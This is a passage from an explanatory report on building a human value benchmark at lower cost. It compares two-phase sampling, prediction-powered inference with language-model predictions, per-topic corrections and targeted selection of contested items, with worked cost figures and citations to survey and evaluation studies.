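A label with a written reason costs $0.52 and a plain label costs $0.14, a ratio of about 3.7. At a correlation of 0.8, that is just below the ratio at which two-phase sampling breaks even. Blank responses and AI-written text raise the ratio to about 4.5, but even then two-phase sampling saves less than 5%.

Plain labels cost nothing extra if the team already has them or wants them for another purpose, and any correlation between plain and reflective labels reduces the number of reflective labels needed. When the reflective labels include written reasons, reducing the subset from 1,894 items to 900 saves almost $13,000. This is less than the $17,600 the plain labels would cost, so the saving alone doesn't justify buying them.

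All these savings depend on a correlation that the team has to measure. A pilot that collected both plain and briefed labels on 50 items would cost about $3,200. If it found a correlation of 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.88. Two-phase sampling with $50 briefings breaks even at 0.46, so it would be worthwhile across that whole range. With written reasons it breaks even at 0.82, which is inside the range, so the pilot wouldn't show whether it was worthwhile.

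### Model predictions in place of plain labels

A language model can predict how people will answer all 5,000 items for perhaps $50. Prediction-powered inference uses such predictions in the same way that two-phase sampling uses plain labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

> average prediction for all items + average of (human score − prediction) in the subset

If the model overestimates approval by 10 points on average, the second term subtracts about 10 points. Even large prediction errors therefore don't bias the result if the team chose the subset at random.

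*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula for prediction-powered inference (PPI) is identical to one that survey statisticians published in the 1970s. A later version of PPI multiplies the predictions by a slope, which makes it the same as the regression method above. When predictions are poor, the slope shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human scores.

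Predictions cost almost nothing, so there is no real break-even point. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and people's answers. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the number by 64%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%. The rule assumes many more predictions than human labels, so the reduction is smaller when the human labels already cover a large part of the benchmark.

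The next table compares designs that estimate the average briefed score equally precisely.

| Available for all 5,000 items | Correlation with briefed scores | Items that need briefed labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1,894 | $115,000 |
| Plain labels | 0.8 | 900 | $72,000 |
| Model predictions | 0.8 | 900 | $55,000 |
| Model predictions | 0.5 | 1,569 | $95,000 |

A model whose predictions correlated at 0.7 would be about as good value as plain labels that correlated at 0.8.

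### Tests on survey data

The gains have been much smaller in the largest test on social surveys. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) applied the method to two American surveys, with 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the National Health Interview Survey. They predicted each person's answers from characteristics such as age, education and income, and used census records on more than three million people as the large sample without answers.

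They report gains in effective sample size. A 10% gain means that 1,000 interviews are as informative as 1,100 would be without predictions.

| Source of predictions | Average gain, opinions | Average gain, health |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on earlier surveys | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Statistical models trained on the same survey | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

A few opinion-survey questions did better, including one on legalising marijuana, with a gain of more than 20%. But demographic facts predicted many political and social attitudes poorly. By the rule of thumb, a 2.8% gain corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17.

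A value benchmark should be an easier case, because the team needs to predict how the average verdict differs between items, not how people differ from each other. The model's input also includes the whole scenario, which is far more informative about the likely verdict than a respondent's age is about their politics. Still, the survey results are a good reason to measure the correlation before cutting the human sample.

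Language models compared best with statistical models when there was little training data. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with the real answers, about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people. Trained on 5,000 people, the statistical model reached 0.49. A benchmark team could start with a language model's predictions and later train a statistical model on the first few hundred reflective scores. The team would have to predict each item with a model that wasn't trained on that item's score, or the predictions would look more accurate than they are.

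Predicting how much reflection changes people's answers is a different task from predicting the answers themselves. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) discusses two large comparisons between the experimental effects that language models predicted and those that researchers found in people. The correlation was roughly 0.85 in one and roughly 0.5 in the other, and the models overestimated the effects in both. A slope can correct the overestimate, but under the rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.85 would save 72% of human labels, while 0.5 would save only 25%.

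Hullman and colleagues also warn against checking that a model matches people in one study and then replacing them with it in the next. A model that matches people on kidney items may still have a systematic error on family disputes. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) therefore keeps human answers as the standard and uses predictions only to add information to them.

### Averages and single items

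The correction gives a sound average over the benchmark, but it doesn't show what people would think about a particular item after reflection. If nobody has read a briefing on Maria and Peter, the team can only estimate that item's reflective score from its plain one. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores and a standard deviation of 30 points across items, the margin of error is about 35 points. Ten briefed labels on the item would give a slightly smaller margin.

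For this reason, the team should publish reflective scores only for the 900 items that have them. Those items are a usable benchmark on their own, and the other 4,100 can still help the team score a model. The team can measure how far the model's answers are from people's plain answers on every item and from their reflective answers on the 900. It can then apply the correction to those distances instead of to the scores.

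The correlation between the two sets of distances may be lower than the correlation between the scores. In the survey test, Wei and Zhu similarly found that predictions usually helped less with relationships between variables than with averages. When a team compares two models, Chen and colleagues' formula for paired data implies that the relevant correlation is between the models' difference on plain answers and their difference on reflective ones. A pilot should therefore measure the correlation for the comparison the team wants to make.

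Each topic's average needs its own correction. Suppose briefings raise approval by 10 points on medical items but don't change it on family disputes. If the team applied one overall correction to both, the estimated gap between the topics would be wrong by 10 points. Mozer shows that collecting more labels doesn't reduce this kind of error, but correcting each topic with its own reflective labels removes it.

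With 50 topics, however, each would have only about 18 of the 900 items. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) developed a method for such cases in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. The method uses the other topics to estimate how cheap scores relate to human ones, then corrects the result with the topic's own labels. They tested it on chatbots' answers to questions about the 2024 American presidential election. People rated how much an answer changed when the chatbot received different information about the user's politics or background, and GPT-5-mini supplied the cheap ratings. Using data from other comparisons gave noticeably narrower margins of error when human labels were scarce.

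The method improves on an ordinary slope only if the relationship is curved. It could well be curved for reflection, for instance if briefings change scores near 50% a lot but don't change scores near 0% and 100%.

### Contested items

Plain labels and model predictions may be least informative about the items that divide people, which are often the ones a value benchmark most needs to get right. Part of the problem is statistical. If the true share of "yes" answers lies between 40% and 60% on every contested item, scores from two separate groups of 25 people would correlate at only about 0.25, even if reflection changed nobody's mind, because chance differences between the groups would be larger than the real differences between items. At that correlation, two-phase sampling saves money only if reflective labels cost more than 62 times as much as plain ones.

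Models also do worse on such items. Dillion et al. reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's, but their scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to severely harming someone. On the stories in *MoCa*, many of them divisive, language models' answers matched people's less than half the time. Newer models may do better, but a high correlation across a wide range of scenarios is weak evidence of how well a model handles the difficult ones.

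A weak correlation makes the method less efficient, but it doesn't bias the average. If plain scores don't predict reflective labels on contested items, the slope for those items will be close to zero and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the reflective labels. The team should calculate the correlation separately for contested items and expect to pay for more reflective labels on them.

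### Using models to build a standard for models

If a model's predictions help set the standard, similar models might score well because they share its errors. This would be a serious problem if the team used predictions as the answers to the 4,100 items without reflective labels. Prediction-powered inference removes the model's average error by comparing its predictions with human answers, so a better model narrows the margin of error without changing what is being estimated. For example, a model that favoured younger patients would predict too much approval for giving Maria the kidney, and the human labels on the random subset would correct for this on average.

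This defence depends on a fixed prediction method. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows that a few defensible choices about how to generate simulated answers can greatly change how well those answers match human data. If a team tried many prompts and kept the one that produced the most convenient average, it would bring back the bias that the correction removes, so it should choose the prompt using separate items. It should also predict all 5,000 items with the same version of the model, because companies often update their models without notice, as Mozer points out.

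The correction also can't remove a model's influence on the human answers if annotators paste in its verdicts or read its slanted briefings. Money saved by collecting fewer reflective labels is therefore well spent on checking the ones collected.

### Choosing items by disagreement

Selecting items with equal probability spends many reflective labels on items where reflection changes little, so the team can do better by varying the probabilities. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) recommends making an item's chance of selection proportional to the typical size of the cheap score's error on similar items, and always getting the expensive label for items with very large expected errors.

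Suppose plain scores typically differ from reflective scores by 8 points on the less contested half of the items and by 24 points on the more contested half. The team should then select contested items three times as often, so 900 briefed items would include 675 contested ones and 225 others. Random selection would need 1,125 items for the same precision, so targeted selection saves 20% of the briefed labels, or about $13,600. If the typical errors were equal in both halves, targeted selection would save nothing.

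The team must then weight each item's correction by one divided by its chance of selection. In this example, contested items have a 27% chance and a weight of 3.7, and the others have a 9% chance and a weight of 11.1. Suppose briefings raise approval by 10 points on contested items and don't change it on the others, so the true average change is 5 points. The team would report 7.5 points if it didn't use weights, because three-quarters of the briefed items are contested. Weighting corrects for this and gives an estimate of 5 points on average.

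Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of selection. The textbook chapter on two-phase sampling mentions a European soil survey of about 22,000 sites, chosen from a larger survey in which each site's probability of selection was either zero or unknown. Researchers therefore can't use the standard corrections and have to rely on a model. A benchmark team that briefed respondents only on its most divisive items would have the same problem.

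Methods for correcting ordinary labels don't carry over directly to reflective judgments. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had one language model label images and text and another flag likely mistakes for people to review. On most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within two percentage points of models trained entirely on human labels, and the method saved up to 90% of the cost of human labeling. Those tasks have correct answers, such as the make of a car. When people disagree about who should get a kidney, a flagged label isn't necessarily a mistake, and people's judgments on unflagged items may still change after reflection.

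Disagreement among plain labels is a convenient guide for selecting items because the team has already paid for those labels. Measuring instability by collecting a second answer for every plain label would cost $17,600, more than the targeted selection saves in this example. The second answers would also add little if unstable items are mostly the ones people disagree on, as they were in the kidney studies.

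But looking for disagreement can miss items on which almost everyone makes the same mistake. If respondents wrongly believed that patients could wait on dialysis indefinitely without harm, they might agree at first and change their minds together after reading a briefing. Predicting such items from their wording is risky too. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed ratings of offensive and hateful language in four datasets and found that the features of texts and raters that influenced the ratings varied considerably between datasets.

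A team can learn where reflection matters by sampling in two waves, an approach that *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) develops for studies with expensive measurements. The team might brief respondents on 300 randomly chosen items, see which kinds of item had the least predictable scores, and favor those kinds when selecting the other 600. Giving every remaining item at least a 5% chance of selection in the second wave would keep some apparently settled questions in the sample and prevent a few items with very large weights from dominating the result.
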